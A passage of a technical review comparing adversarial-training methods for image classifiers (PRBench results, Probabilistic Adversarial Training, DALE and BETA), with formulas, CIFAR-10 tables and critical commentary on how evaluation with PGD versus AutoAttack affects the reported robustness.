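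Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger than expected. With changes four times as large, the adversarially trained network kept 94.9% of its correct answers on average, compared with 70.5% for the network trained on uniform noise and 68.3% for CVaR. A network trained on Gaussian noise kept only 85.3%, but because it was more accurate on clean images, it still classified about 80% of all images correctly, the same as the adversarially trained network.

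The benchmark also casts doubt on one of the original claims. Robey and colleagues reported, based on tests with PGD, that a stricter tolerance makes a CVaR network more robust to attack, so that $\rho$ moves it smoothly from the average case towards the worst case. In *PRBench*, the CVaR network had 33.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0% under AutoAttack, so at least for that network, the apparent protection came from a weak test.

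### Tilting the other way

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses a random search to generate adversarial versions of the training images, then weights each one in proportion to $e^{-\beta\ell}$, so images with higher losses count for less. This is meant to stop outliers and mislabelled images from dominating training.

On CIFAR-10 with a standard network, this raised accuracy under strong random noise from 77.0% to 80.6%, compared with ordinary adversarial training. With noise half as strong, the gain was only 0.3 points. Accuracy under PGD attacks fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. That 13-point loss is a lot to accept for a gain of 0.3 to 3.6 points under noise, and the comparison doesn't include plain training on noise.

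The weights probably don't explain much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest $\beta = 0.001$, and at that value an image with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of an image with no loss. Removing the weights lowered accuracy under strong noise by about three points for a wide network but changed it by less than 0.1 points for a smaller one on CIFAR-100. If the experiments used a $\beta$ that small, random variation between training runs is a more likely cause of the three-point drop.

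### A limit on the ordinary loss

Designers who do expect attacks can keep the worst-case objective and limit the damage to clean accuracy. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta;\,x,\,y)\big] \le b.$$

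Their method, DALE, puts a multiplier on the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier rose early in training. After several passes through the data, the network met the limit $b$ and the multiplier fell, which left more weight on robustness. They prove that, under certain assumptions, some solution of the multiplier problem will also nearly meet the limit on new data. A fixed penalty has no such guarantee, because standard theory covers only the sum of the two losses.

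DALE also replaces the search for the single worst change with sampling. The largest loss over all changes is the same as the largest average loss over all probability distributions of changes, since a distribution can concentrate near the worst one. If the distribution has to stay spread out to some degree, the best one for the attacker is

$$p(\delta) = \frac{\max\big(\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)-\mu,\; 0\big)}{\gamma},$$

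where $\mu$ is a cutoff and $\gamma$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose three changes have losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3. With $\mu = 0$, the attacker picks them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. With $\mu = 1$, it never picks the first and picks the third 80% of the time. A maximum would always pick the third.

The right $\mu$ is unknown, so DALE sets it to zero. In practice it then samples with a search that closely resembles PGD:

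$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\Big[\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\nabla_\delta \log \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise and $T$ sets its strength. When $T=0$, this is exactly PGD, because taking the logarithm of the loss doesn't change which direction raises it.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The last two rows use DALE's sampling but keep the weight on the ordinary loss fixed.

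| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, limit 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, limit 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, limit 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

With a limit of 0.8, DALE beat both plain adversarial training and TRADES on clean accuracy and on accuracy under attack. Robey and colleagues credit this to the changing multiplier, but a fixed weight of 0.1 did almost as well. Its clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher than DALE's and its accuracy under attack was 0.6 points lower, and it beat DALE with a limit of 0.5 on both measures. Accuracy under attack rose steadily as they lowered the fixed weight from 1.0 to 0.1, and they didn't try anything lower. The multiplier is more practical because the designer sets a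 loss instead of guessing a weight, but the evidence that it trains better networks is weak.

DALE's leads are also small enough that they could depend on the attack. Robey and colleagues chose their settings by PGD accuracy on held-out images and tested the networks only with PGD and its one-step version. Testing only with PGD can be misleading. In *PRBench*, MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images, led the plain method by 4.4 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack. The benchmark didn't include DALE, so DALE's 2-point lead over plain adversarial training still hasn't been tested under AutoAttack.

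### Different losses for attacker and defender

The remaining compromise is BETA, in which the attacker maximises the margin of a wrong class over the correct one while the network trains on cross-entropy. Robey, Cevher and three co-authors justify using different objectives by noting that cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never lower than the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training the network to lower cross-entropy therefore eventually lowers the error too, but an attacker that raises cross-entropy may still leave the error at zero.

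If $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$, the attacker and the network solve

$$\delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{j \ne y}\big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta^*,\,y)\big].$$

The attack fools the network if the highest margin is positive, and no allowed change can fool it if that margin is negative. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, so on CIFAR-10 each step needs nine gradients instead of one.

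The table shows how well BETA avoided robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. It gives each network's lowest accuracy across five attacks, at the checkpoint that did best on validation data and at the end of training.

| Training | Clean accuracy, best | Lowest accuracy under attack, best | Lowest accuracy under attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
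| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With early stopping, the 10-step version was only 0.7 points more robust than plain adversarial training, though it had 1.7 points more clean accuracy. Its main benefit is that nobody has to decide when to stop training. Early stopping needs some validation images and regular testing, but that probably takes less compute than running nine searches for every image.

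The evidence for the new attack itself is stronger. On nine leading networks from RobustBench, it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack with far fewer steps. This supports the argument that an attacker should maximise the margin. However, one of AutoAttack's components, which also aims at particular wrong classes, did at least as well on all nine. The paper didn't test the networks trained with BETA against the full AutoAttack.

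*PRBench* contains an independent test of the broader idea that the attacker's loss matters. One variant differs from plain adversarial training only in that loss. The attacker maximises the disagreement between the network's outputs on the original and altered images, as in TRADES, while the network still trains on ordinary cross-entropy. The gap between adversarial accuracy on training and test images fell from 25.0 to 14.6 points, and clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.3% to 44.8%, so this variant overfitted less without becoming more robust.
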